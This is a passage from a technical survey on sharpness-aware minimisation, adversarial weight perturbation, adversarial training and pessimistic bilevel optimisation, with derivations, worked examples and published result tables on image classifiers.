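Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted QUAM to networks that outline organs in medical images. Each pixel is a separate classification, so searching for every possible wrong answer is infeasible. They tried three kinds of target: marking the whole picture as organ or as background, copying outlines from other patients, and slightly growing or shrinking the network's own outline. On eye photographs, the correlations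 between the resulting uncertainty and disagreement among several experts' outlines were 0.56, 0.55 and 0.70 respectively. The choice of $Q$ mattered a great deal, even with the same limit on the training loss. Longer searches improved the correlation up to about 40 iterations, after which it levelled off.

The method's advantage over others varied by dataset. For uncertainty due to ambiguous images, its correlation on eye photographs was 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the next best method. On prostate scans it was 0.62 against 0.60, with only seven test cases. Jebril and colleagues show that fragile pixels tend to be ones experts also find ambiguous, but we can't infer from this how close the search came to the worst outline that fits the data.

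### When the ball is a fair substitute

The ball gives the right direction when $H^{-1}q$ is parallel to $q$. This happens if the training loss curves equally in every direction that affects $Q$. More generally, let $\kappa$ be the greatest curvature divided by the smallest. By the Kantorovich inequality, a step along $q$ that uses the whole budget achieves at least this share of the best possible rise in $Q$:

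$$\frac{2\sqrt\kappa}{\kappa+1}.$$

The share is at least 80% at $\kappa=4$ and at least 20% at $\kappa=100$, which is what the example gave. At $\kappa=10{,}000$ the guarantee falls to 2%. The share for a particular $q$ may be much higher, but for a network with nearly flat directions the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

A ball around the current weights is the right set to search when distance from those weights is the real limit. Rounding the weights, for example, does not depend on the training loss, so requiring a low loss would exclude models that rounding can produce. In other problems, such as data poisoning, the ball is used for convenience, because a long constrained search would be too slow for a method that needs a new bad model at every update.

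Changing the shape of the ball can recover part of the difference. For a well-fitted classifier trained on cross-entropy, the Fisher information matrix is close to the Hessian $H$, so replacing the training gradient with $q$ in Fisher SAM's formula gives a direction roughly along $H^{-1}q$. The diagonal version is exact in the two-weight example, but it misses flat directions that require several weights to change together.

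Even a plain ball search can prove that a bad model exists within the low-loss set. If a step along $q$ reaches a model with high $Q$ whose training loss is within the budget, that model belongs to the set. But a much worse model may lie further along a flat direction.

### Distant minima and other architectures

The derivation above describes one bowl in the loss landscape, and both searches start from one trained model. Hsu and Calmon recall an experiment, described in 2001, in which the statistician Leo Breiman retrained a small network 100 times and found 32 different minima with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Some distant minima, such as the rescaled networks discussed earlier, make the same predictions as the original model. Others make different predictions, and the worst of them may be worse than any model in the bowl where the search began.

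QUAM's penalty starts low, so its search may cross a ridge of high training loss before the limit becomes strict, but it isn't guaranteed to. On ImageNet, QUAM searched only the last layer's weights, where the loss has only one minimum, so it missed every model with different features in its earlier layers. Retraining from random starts does reach other minima, but it isn't directed towards bad ones. Starting a directed search from each of several independently trained networks would combine the two approaches, at several times the computation. The result would still depend on which minima the training found.

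Changing a network's weights cannot change its architecture. Schweighofer and colleagues explicitly leave uncertainty about the type of model out of their calculation. Definitions of the Rashomon set differ on whether it can include models with different architectures, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) mentions one that allows this. Under that definition, a lender who finds no contradicting model among networks of one architecture could still have missed an equally accurate one with another architecture.

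## How are inputs and weights perturbed together in adversarial training?

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is adversarial training in which the adversary perturbs both the images and the weights of the network that classifies them. Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, which appeared before SAM and uses almost the same ascent step. They wanted to fix a problem specific to adversarial training, which is that robustness learned on the training images carries over poorly to new ones.

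### The gap between training and test images

Wu and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ordinary adversarial training. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit usually written as 8/255. At the end, robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly) was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. Without attacks, the gap between training and test accuracy is usually below ten points. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) call this robust overfitting, meaning that the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images eventually rises.

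To test whether sharpness was related to the gap, Wu and colleagues moved the weights along random lines and measured the loss on attacked images, crafting new attacks for each shifted model. Earlier studies had found no clear link, but they had reused images crafted against the original model, which do less harm to a shifted one. With new attacks, the loss around the model stayed flat until epoch 103, when test robustness peaked, and then became sharper as the gap widened.

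Across several training methods, a flatter loss around the weights also went with a smaller gap between training and test robustness. Stopping training early gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the best test robustness, because the network had reached only about 60% accuracy on the attacked training images. These comparisons are correlations, but AWP made it possible to change sharpness directly.

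### One minimum over two maxima

The AWP objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v\in V}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in S}\;\ell(w+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The adversary picks one weight shift $v$ from the permitted set $V$ and a separate change $\delta_i$ for every image. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which concerns the fine-tuning of models that combine images and text, describes the weight shift as the work of a second adversary. But both maxima raise the same loss, so they amount to a single joint maximisation:

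$$\max_{v}\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\delta_i}\ell(w+v,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)=\max_{v,\,\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\frac1n\sum_i\ell(w+v,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

The highest value is the same whether the adversary fixes the shift first, fixes all the image changes first, or chooses everything at once.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless remark that the two maximisations are "not exchangeable". Their reason is that the shift has to raise the loss of all the examples together. So the remark is best read as a warning against moving the maximum over $v$ inside the average, which would give every example its own shift. The result could only be higher:

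$$\max_{v}\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\delta_i}\ell(w+v,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_{v_i,\,\delta_i}\ell(w+v_i,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

Suppose the adversary can choose between two weight shifts. When each image is also perturbed to maximise its loss, the first shift gives a picture of a cat a loss of 3 and a picture of a dog a loss of 1. The second gives the cat a loss of 1 and the dog a loss of 2. The highest possible average loss is 2 if both images must share a shift. Choosing a separate shift for each image raises the average to 2.5, but no single network has both of those losses.

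Training with separate weight shifts can still work well. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) reports that the version of SAM that improves accuracy most in practice is 1-SAM, which reduces the subsets described earlier to one example each, so every example gets its own shift. AWP uses one shift for all the images in a batch and computes a new one for the next batch.

Because the joint maximum can't be found for a real network, AWP perturbs the images and the weights in turn. This alternation can get stuck before it reaches the worst case. For example, suppose a model has one weight, 0.2, and an input of 0.5, and its output is their product, which should be as high as possible. The adversary may move each number by up to 1. If it starts with the input, it lowers the input to −0.5 and then raises the weight to 1.2, for an output of −0.6. Changing either number alone can't lower the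 output further, but a weight of −0.8 and an input of 1.5 would give −1.2.

A defence against both attacks also has to divide one safety margin between them. The 2022 paper *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* gives conditions under which a prediction stays the same when the input and weights are both changed. The larger the input change its theorem permits, the smaller the weight change it covers. Once the input change could use up the whole margin, the theorem covers no weight change.

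### One update, step by step

With the default settings, an AWP update goes as follows:

1. Start each image at a random point within its limit and take ten steps of projected gradient descent to raise the loss of the current model. Call the results $x'_i$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the average loss on these images with respect to the weights. Shift every layer $l$ by
$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}.$$
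3. Compute the gradient again on the same images, this time at the shifted model.
4. Shift back and update the original weights: $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+v;\,x')$.

If the images were unaltered, the last three steps would be SAM with a different limit on the weight shift. SAM uses one radius for the whole network, while AWP lets each layer's weights move by a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of their norm. At $\gamma=0.005$, a layer with norm 20 moves by 0.1 and one with norm 2 moves by 0.01.

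This limit removes part of the rescaling problem because the shifts scale with the size of each layer's weights. Rescaling individual units within a layer still changes the result, a problem that adaptive SAM avoids.

Wu and colleagues support AWP with a PAC-Bayesian bound similar to SAM's. Both bounds are vacuous for large networks, so the evidence for AWP is experimental.

### Robustness with and without AWP

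The main comparison used the 18-layer network on three datasets, with five runs each. The test attack took 20 gradient steps and could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The robust accuracies are percentages for the best and last epochs. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Best epoch, without / with AWP | Last epoch, without / with AWP | Clean accuracy at best epoch, without / with AWP |
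|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 / 59.12 | 44.49 / 55.87 | 92.18 / 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 / 55.39 | 44.44 / 54.73 | 85.57 / 82.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 / 30.71 | 20.82 / 30.28 | 56.33 / 54.19 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP's robust accuracy is 2.6 points higher than ordinary adversarial training's at the best epoch and 10.3 points higher at the last. AWP mostly prevents the decline in robustness late in training, so stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right epoch already gives much of the benefit. The best epoch is chosen by robustness on the test images, which slightly inflates both methods' results. Clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, fell with AWP on both CIFAR datasets. Under attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each colour value, AWP raised both robust and clean accuracy on all three datasets.

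A gain in robust accuracy can be an illusion if the attack is too weak to find the harmful changes. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. They tested larger networks on CIFAR-10 and added AWP to five existing methods:

| Method | Robust accuracy, without / with AWP | Clean accuracy, without / with AWP |
|---|---|---|
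| Adversarial training | 52.60 / 54.04 | 86.07 / 85.57 |
| TRADES | 53.08 / 56.17 | 84.65 / 85.36 |
| MART | 51.10 / 54.23 | 84.17 / 84.43 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 / 57.39 | 87.89 / 88.33 |
| RST | 59.53 / 60.05 | 89.69 / 88.25 |

TRADES penalises a network for giving different outputs on the original and the altered image, and MART puts more emphasis on images that the network misclassifies. Pre-training starts from a network trained on other data. RST adds unlabelled images with guessed labels. AWP improved RST by only half a point, perhaps because the extra data also reduces overfitting and so left less for AWP to correct. Against the one-step fast gradient sign method, AWP lowered RST's robust accuracy from 69.60% to 67.94%.

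### How many steps, how large a shift, and why not random noise?

As with SAM, a more accurate search for the weight perturbation did not produce a clearly better model. Robust accuracy was nearly the same with one, five or ten steps on the weights, and alternating two or three times between perturbing the images and the weights helped only slightly. A single step adds about 8% to the training time, so it became the default.

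The size of the weight shift matters more. Fractions between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well for both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. At 0.02, the loss around the model was flattest and the gap between training and test robustness was smallest, but robustness fell on both training and test images because the network could no longer learn the task properly.

Random weight shifts were a poor replacement for AWP's. They raised the loss noticeably only when they were as long as the weights themselves, whereas AWP did so with a shift 200 times shorter. Training with random shifts hardly improved test robustness when they were up to 0.3 times the length of the weights, and made it worse from 0.6. By contrast, Tiwary and Aananth found that random steps achieved about half of SAM's gain on unaltered images, as described earlier. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) notes that random weight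 noise has shown no consistent benefit for generalisation, but finds that networks cope better with random noise in their weights if they are trained with more of it than they will meet in use.

Adversarial training is much faster when the image attack takes only one step, but the network can then suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to shortcuts that individual layers learn, and uses weight perturbations tailored to each layer to prevent it.

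### Does shifting the weights alone protect against altered inputs?

Adversarial training costs clean accuracy and takes many gradient computations per update. SAM usually raises clean accuracy and needs only two. If it also made networks robust, it could replace adversarial training in some applications, as Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, proposed. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, extended the experiments. Their results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 were, in per cent:

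| Training | Clean accuracy | Each colour value changed by up to 1/255 | AutoAttack, total change up to 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 |

SAM resists these attacks better than ordinary training without losing clean accuracy. Adding image attacks to the weight shift, as AWP does, gives far more robustness than the weight shift alone. AWP reached 80.1% against AutoAttack with a clean accuracy of 82.0%. SAM's exact figures need some caution because its AutoAttack result at a radius of 0.3 is 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another.

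The attacks were also very weak. A limit of 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, an eighth of the limit in the AWP experiments. Wei and colleagues doubled it to 2/255 on CIFAR-100, and almost all of SAM's protection disappeared:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Up to 1/255 | Up to 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 78.7 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
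| Adversarial, 1/255 | 73.1 | 60.4 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 70.1 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 50.4 |

Adversarial training at 1/255 is a fairer comparison for SAM than the last row, where the network lost clean accuracy because it was trained to withstand attacks much stronger than those in the test. At 1/255, adversarial training gives clean accuracy 5.6 points lower than SAM's but more than doubles robust accuracy against attacks of that size. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report that such mild adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by only 0.9 points relative to ordinary training. SAM is the better choice only for someone who cannot accept even that loss.

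SAM's benefit also depends on the baseline and the network. Zhang and colleagues open by comparing SAM's 25.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 3.4% for networks trained with Adam, but plain SGD reached 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, the gain against AutoAttack was 11.9 points for the 18-layer network, 2.4 for a wider one and 2.9 for a vision transformer. On images degraded by noise, blur, fog and other ordinary causes, SAM scored lower than SGD, at 32.6% against 34.9%.

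On text, SAM compared better with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge film reviews and attacked it by replacing words in the reviews. SAM cut the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Training on reviews altered by one attack lowered that attack's success rate slightly more than SAM did, but protected less well than SAM against the other attack.

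### How far the likeness between the two attacks goes

Both papers explain SAM's robustness by a duality between inputs and weights. A linear layer computes $Wx$. Altering the input changes the result by $W\delta$, and shifting the weights by $A$ changes it by $Ax$. For a single input, the adversary can always choose a weight shift with the same effect as an input attack:

$$A=\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Ax=W\delta.$$

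*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) uses a similar equivalence for changes to the signals inside a network, and states that it holds for a given input. It can fail when there are several inputs. For example, suppose a layer has one output and weights $(1,\,1)$. The input $(3,\,4)$ gives 7, and subtracting 0.5 from both entries lowers the output to 6, as does shifting the weights by $(-0.12,\,-0.16)$. For the input $(4,\,-3)$, the same subtraction lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the same weight shift leaves it at 1.

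A network can therefore withstand every small shared weight shift and still be vulnerable to attacks on single images. SAM's adversary raises the average loss over a batch. If a shift raised the loss on one image out of 128 by 1.28 without changing the others, the average would rise by only 0.01, and SAM would do little to prevent it. In convolutional networks, the mismatch arises even within a single image, because the same weights process every patch, while an attacker can change each patch differently.

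The two papers also analyse a simple classifier. One feature of its input agrees with the label with probability $p$ and is too large for a small attack to reverse. Each of $n$ other features is only slightly informative, with an average of $\eta$ in the direction of the label, so a small attack can undermine it. Let $R$ be the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the others. Zhang and colleagues derive

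$$R_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\eta},\qquad R_{\text{adversarial}}=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}\,R_{\text{ordinary}},\qquad R_{\text{SAM}}\approx\Big(1+\tfrac23\rho^2\Big)R_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the input attack and $\rho$ the weight shift. Both methods make the classifier rely more on the robust feature, but to very different degrees. With $\eta=0.1$, adversarial training at $\epsilon=0.05$ doubles $R$, while SAM at $\rho=0.1$ increases it by 0.7%. To double it, SAM would need a radius of about 1.2, far outside the range for which the approximation holds. The model shows why SAM might help at all, but its tiny effect cannot account for the gains on real images.

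*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to another explanation. It separates altered images that change features the network really uses from those that exploit accidental quirks, or "bugs". A residual network trained with SAM on CIFAR-10 had markedly fewer successful attacks of the second kind than one trained with SGD. However, SAM did not increase the amount of change needed to manipulate the features themselves. This counts against the claim that SAM works by learning more robust features. It would also explain why SAM's protection fades so quickly as attacks get stronger, since removing bugs no longer helps once an attack can alter real features.

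### Flat weights and confident mistakes

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) concludes from theory that flatness implies robustness close to an input but not further away. In the experiments, altered images often lay in large flat regions where the model was confidently wrong. The loss is high throughout such a region, and neither its slope nor its curvature reveals the mistake.

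Walter and colleagues used flatness to certify a distance from the input within which the loss can rise only by a stated amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) argues that even this guarantee close to the input needs a correction. The derivation leaves out the gradient of the loss because it assumes that training has reached a minimum. At a minimum, however, only the average gradient across examples must be zero, and the gradients of individual examples need not be.

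Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1, two of them labelled as one class and the third as another. The best model gives the majority class a probability of ⅔. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of a majority example by 0.00232, over 210 times what the certificate allows. The repaired version keeps the slope. If $h$ stands for the signals that enter the last layer, $g_h$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and $D$ for the greatest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, then any change $d$ satisfies

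$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\;\le\;\|g_h\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2.$$

In the counterexample, the repaired bound is 0.002317 and the actual rise is 0.002316. Opazo also tested five residual networks on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. When the signals inside the network moved by a thousandth of their length, the missing slope term was typically ten times as large as the curvature term. The repaired bound held in every test, but it covers only changes to these internal signals. Certifying an image also requires knowing how far a change in its pixels can move them.

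### What adversarial training does to sharpness by itself

AWP and SAM are designed to reduce sharpness. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, found that attacking only the inputs can reduce it too. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 with gradients from the whole dataset and a constant learning rate $\eta$. In ordinary training, the greatest curvature usually climbs to about $2/\eta$, the stability limit of gradient descent described earlier, and stays near it. In adversarial training, it also climbed at first but then oscillated down to values far below $2/\eta$. When Feng and Paudice replaced the attacks with small random changes to the data, the curvature behaved as in ordinary training, so the fall comes from the attacks and not merely from changing the images.

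They explain the fall with a model of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, whose output $xy$ should be zero. Ordinary training can stop at $x=0$ with a large $y$, where the curvature is $y^2$ and can be close to $2/\eta$. If an adversary can change $x$ by up to $c$, it can always make $x$ nonzero, so the learner has to bring $y$ to zero instead. The curvature is then $(|x|+c)^2$, and under some conditions training ends with $|x|$ at most of order $\sqrt\eta$. For example, if $\eta=0.01$, $c=0.1$ and $x$ ends at 0.1, the curvature is 0.04, compared with the limit of $2/\eta=200$.

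This seems to conflict with the observation behind AWP that adversarially trained networks become sharper late in training, but the two groups measured sharpness differently. Feng and Paudice held the attacked images fixed when they computed the curvature, while Wu and colleagues generated new attacks for each model with shifted weights, which gives higher losses. The learning rates also differed. In the AWP experiments, the rate fell to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 100, three epochs before robustness peaked, which raised the limit $2/\eta$ tenfold. This may have let the network settle in a sharper region than it could before. Nobody has yet tested this by running AWP and ordinary adversarial training at the same constant rate with both measures of sharpness.

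## When does the problem become min-max-min, and how is it solved?

In adversarial training and SAM, the party that wants to avoid a bad model also sets the weights. The problem gains a third layer when one party makes a choice and another then trains a model that depends on it. For example, a health agency may choose which patient records to publish, and hospitals then train their own diagnostic models on them. Different random initialisations lead to different models, and the agency wants even the worst of them to be acceptable.

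Let $z$ be the outer choice, $L(w;z)$ the training loss that follows from it, and $Q(z,w)$ the loss that the outer player cares about. Planning for the worst trained model means solving

$$\min_{z}\;\max_{w\in S(z)}\;Q(z,w),\qquad S(z)=\arg\min_{w'}L(w';z).$$

The outer player minimises over $z$. The maximum is taken over the set $S(z)$ to find the worst model, and training, which is a minimisation, determines which models are in that set. Mathematicians call this a pessimistic bilevel problem, with the agency as leader and the hospital as follower. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes it as effectively "a three level task", because the solver has to find the least favourable of the trained models.

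### Optimists and pessimists

The optimistic version replaces the maximum with a minimum. It assumes that a follower with several equally good models will settle on the one that suits the leader best. Suppose the agency has two choices of data, each of which allows two trained models:

| Data choice | Outer loss, first model | Outer loss, second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 5 |

The optimist picks A, expecting a loss of 1. The pessimist picks B, because its worst-case loss is 5, compared with 9 for A. If nine training runs in ten produced the first model, the average loss would be 1.8 for A and 4.1 for B, so B is the better choice only for someone who cannot tolerate an occasional loss of 9.

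*A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) points out that the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide when training has a single solution for every $z$. Large networks have many solutions, so the difference matters for them, but researchers have paid more attention to the optimistic version because it is easier to solve. In that version, $z$ and $w$ are both chosen to lower the same loss, so a solver can search over pairs of them. *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) notes that this simplification can change the problem's local solutions.

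Both versions also assume that training finds the lowest loss for every $z$. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) notes that admitting local minima generally changes the answer. Suppose training on B sometimes stops at a poor local minimum with an outer loss of 12. The formal problem excludes that model, so the pessimist still picks B, even though A has the better worst case in practice.

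### Why nearly optimal models belong in the set

A pessimistic problem may have no best choice at all. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* uses an example from 1987 to show that a bilevel problem can be ill-defined. The example has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1, a training loss of $-zw$ and an outer loss of $z^2+w^2$. Training leads to $w=1$ if $z$ is positive and to $w=0$ if $z$ is negative. At $z=0$, every $w$ gives the same training loss.

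The optimist picks $z=0$ and expects a loss of 0. The pessimist expects a loss of 1 at $z=0$, but only 0.01 at $z=-0.1$ and 0.0001 at $z=-0.01$. The pessimist therefore has no best choice, because the loss keeps falling as $z$ approaches 0 but jumps to 1 when $z$ reaches it. A theorem in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* rules this out when the functions are smooth enough, the permitted region is bounded and closed, and the set of solutions is lower semi-continuous. Lower semi-continuity means that every model that is optimal for one choice of $z$ has a close neighbour that is optimal for any slightly different choice. This condition fails here because most values of $w$ are optimal only at $z=0$.

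A small tolerance solves the problem by giving the pessimist a best choice away from zero. Let the set contain every $w$ whose training loss is within 0.01 of the lowest. At $z=-0.1$, $w$ can be as high as 0.1, so the worst outer loss is 0.02, and no other $z$ gives a lower value. At $z=-0.01$, $w$ can reach 1, and the worst outer loss is just over 1.

This larger set is the low-loss set, with the threshold measured from the lowest achievable loss. It is also more realistic, since training rarely reaches an exact minimum. *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) studies leaders who guard against every nearly optimal response. It recounts an earlier result for pessimistic problems in which the leader's choice does not affect the follower's constraints. Fully linear ones can be solved in polynomial time, but non-linear ones are strongly NP-hard.

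### Why the order of moves matters

As the sine example at the start showed, swapping a minimum and a maximum can change the answer. The same happens with data choices. Suppose that the random start of training decides which model comes out, and that the outer losses are:

| | Start 1 | Start 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data choice A | 1 | 9 |
| Data choice B | 5 | 4 |

If the agency has to choose the data first, the worst loss is 9 with A and 5 with B, so it picks B and can guarantee 5. If it learns the start first, it picks A for start 1 and B for start 2, with losses of 1 and 4, and can guarantee 4. Moving second is never a disadvantage, which is what the minimax inequality expresses:

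$$\max_{s}\min_{z}f(z,s)\;\le\;\min_{z}\max_{s}f(z,s).$$

The proof takes one line. For any particular $z'$ and $s'$,

$$\min_zf(z,s')\;\le\;f(z',s')\;\le\;\max_sf(z',s),$$

and since this holds for every $s'$ on the left and every $z'$ on the right, it holds for the largest left-hand side and the smallest right-hand side.

In the table, both starts are available whatever the agency does, but in the pessimistic bilevel problem the set of trained models depends on $z$. Swapping the order there is meaningless rather than just inaccurate, because nobody can pick the worst model trained on the data before the data exist.

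A penalty turns the problem into a min-max-min with a single payoff:

$$\min_z\;\max_w\;\min_u\;\Big[Q(z,w)-c\,\big(L(w;z)-L(u;z)\big)\Big].$$

Here $u$ is a model trained in the ordinary way to find the lowest training loss, and $w$ is penalised by $c$ for each unit of training loss above that level. The penalty must be large enough to rule out badly trained models. Suppose choice A also allows a badly trained model with an outer loss of 20 and a training loss 0.5 above the lowest. At $c=10$ its penalised outer loss is $20 - 10 \times 0.5 = 15$, so it displaces the properly trained model, which has an outer loss of 9. The properly trained model is preferred only when $c$ is above 22.

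The last two optimisations in this formula can be swapped because no term contains both $w$ and $u$. A solver can therefore minimise the payoff over $z$ and $u$ together while maximising it over $w$, which is an ordinary min-max problem. The solver still has to train one good model and search for one bad one each time $z$ changes.

### Four ways to handle the training layer

To improve $z$ by gradient descent, the outer player needs to know how the trained model responds to it. Writing $J=dw/dz$ for that response, the chain rule gives

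$$\frac{dQ}{dz}=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial z}+J^\top\nabla_wQ.$$

A problem with one weight shows how four strategies deal with $J$. Let the training loss be $\tfrac14(w^2-z)^2$, the outer loss be $(w-1)^2$, and $z$ be any number from 0.25 to 4. Training has two solutions, $\sqrt z$ and $-\sqrt z$. The optimist picks $z=1$ and expects an outer loss of 0, although the other solution, $w=-1$, has an outer loss of 4. The pessimist picks $z=0.25$, where the two solutions have outer losses of 0.25 and 2.25.

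Unrolling treats the whole training run as one long formula and differentiates through every step. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the response builds up as

$$J_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)J_t-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w\,\partial z},$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss at step $t$. Take $z=1.21$, a start at $w=1$ and $\eta=0.1$. After five steps, $w$ is 1.07 and $J$ is 0.34, and further training would bring them to 1.10 and 0.45. The calculation is exact for this run. A run from $w=-1$ would instead end near −1.10, where the outer loss is 4.41.

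Implicit differentiation skips the steps and uses the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. If $z$ changes slightly, the gradient at the new minimum must also be zero, so

$$HJ+\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w\,\partial z}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad J=-H^{-1}\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w\,\partial z}.$$

In the example, this formula gives 0.45 directly. If a large network's loss is nearly flat in some directions, $H$ has no usable inverse, so the formula needs the same kind of damping as the search over the low-loss set.

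With alternating updates, the solver takes a few training steps, then a few steps on $z$ with the weights fixed, and repeats. Fixing the weights sets $J$ to zero in the outer gradient. In the example, $z$ affects the outer loss only through training, so the remaining gradient is zero and $z$ never moves. Omitting $J$ is harmless when both players minimise the same loss, because then $\nabla_wQ=\nabla_wL$, which is zero at a minimum, so the missing term is also zero.

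The SAM shortcut trains one model and then perturbs its weights:

$$\min_z\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;Q\big(z,\,w^*(z)+v\big),\qquad w^*(z)\in\arg\min_wL(w;z).$$

An ascent step on $Q$ finds the perturbation. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, use this form to plan for a model's retraining on poisoned data. The shortcut deals only with the maximum and does not supply $J$, so the outer player still needs another strategy, or a substitute objective, to improve $z$.

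In the example, suppose training always starts from a positive weight and the radius is 0.1. The highest outer loss in the ball is $(|\sqrt z-1|+0.1)^2$, which is lowest at $z=1$. Even with an exact search of the ball, the shortcut therefore gives the optimist's choice and predicts a worst loss of 0.01, although the other trained model, $w=-1$, has a loss of 4. A larger radius does not fix this. At a radius of 2, the ball around $w=1$ reaches −1, but it also reaches 3, which training on $z=1$ would never produce, and the shortcut still gives $z=1$ instead of 0.25.

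| Strategy | What it assumes | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | The outer player knows the start, the algorithm and the number of steps | Other starts and any further training |
| Implicit differentiation | Training has reached a minimum that curves upwards in every direction | The path taken and all other minima |
| Alternating updates | The model keeps up with changes in $z$ | How the trained weights respond to $z$ |
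| Training, then perturbing | The worst trained model is close to the one at hand | Distant minima, and whether the perturbed model still fits the data |

All four follow one trained model at a time, so covering several minima again requires several starts.

### SharpDRO has one minimum and two maxima

Several published methods combine SAM with a search for the worst data. They build on group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss on the worst one. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), the adversary can choose any mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is an average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. According to the same paper, a low training loss on every group need not carry over to new data. A flatter minimum might close this gap.

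Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, proposed SharpDRO for image classifiers whose training pictures contain different amounts of noise. Each noise level is a group. With $L_s$ for the loss on level $s$ and $q_s$ for the weight that the adversary gives it, the objective is

$$\min_w\Big\{L(w,q^*)+\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\big[L(w+v,q^*)-L(w,q^*)\big]\Big\},$$

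$$q^*\in\arg\max_qL(w,q),\qquad L(w,q)=\sum_sq_sL_s(w).$$

Only one of the three nested optimisations is a minimisation, so the problem is not min-max-min. The learner picks the weights to minimise the loss, the adversary picks the noise level that is worst for those weights, and the adversary then shifts the weights to raise the loss at that level. Huang and colleagues call the problem bilevel, which is fair because $q^*$ is itself the solution to an optimisation problem. However, that inner problem is a maximisation over data, and no layer trains a new model in response to an earlier choice.

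SharpDRO's adversary fixes the noise level before shifting the weights, so the two maxima do not merge into a joint one as they do in adversarial weight perturbation. Suppose the loss on level 1 is 1.0 and can rise to 1.1 within the ball, while the loss on level 2 is 0.9 and can rise to 1.4. The adversary chooses level 1 because the loss there starts higher, and reaches 1.1, whereas a joint search would find 1.4 on level 2.

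The published code solves a different problem again. Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, first observe that the two copies of $L(w,q^*)$ in the objective cancel, leaving the highest loss in the ball on the worst level. They then trace what the code does at each update:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the average loss over all the images, and use it for the ascent step $\hat v=\rho g/\|g\|$.
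2. Multiply the weight of each noise level by $e^{\beta L_s(w)}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the weighted gradient $g'=\sum_sq_s\nabla L_s(w+\hat v)$.
4. Update $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(g+g')$.

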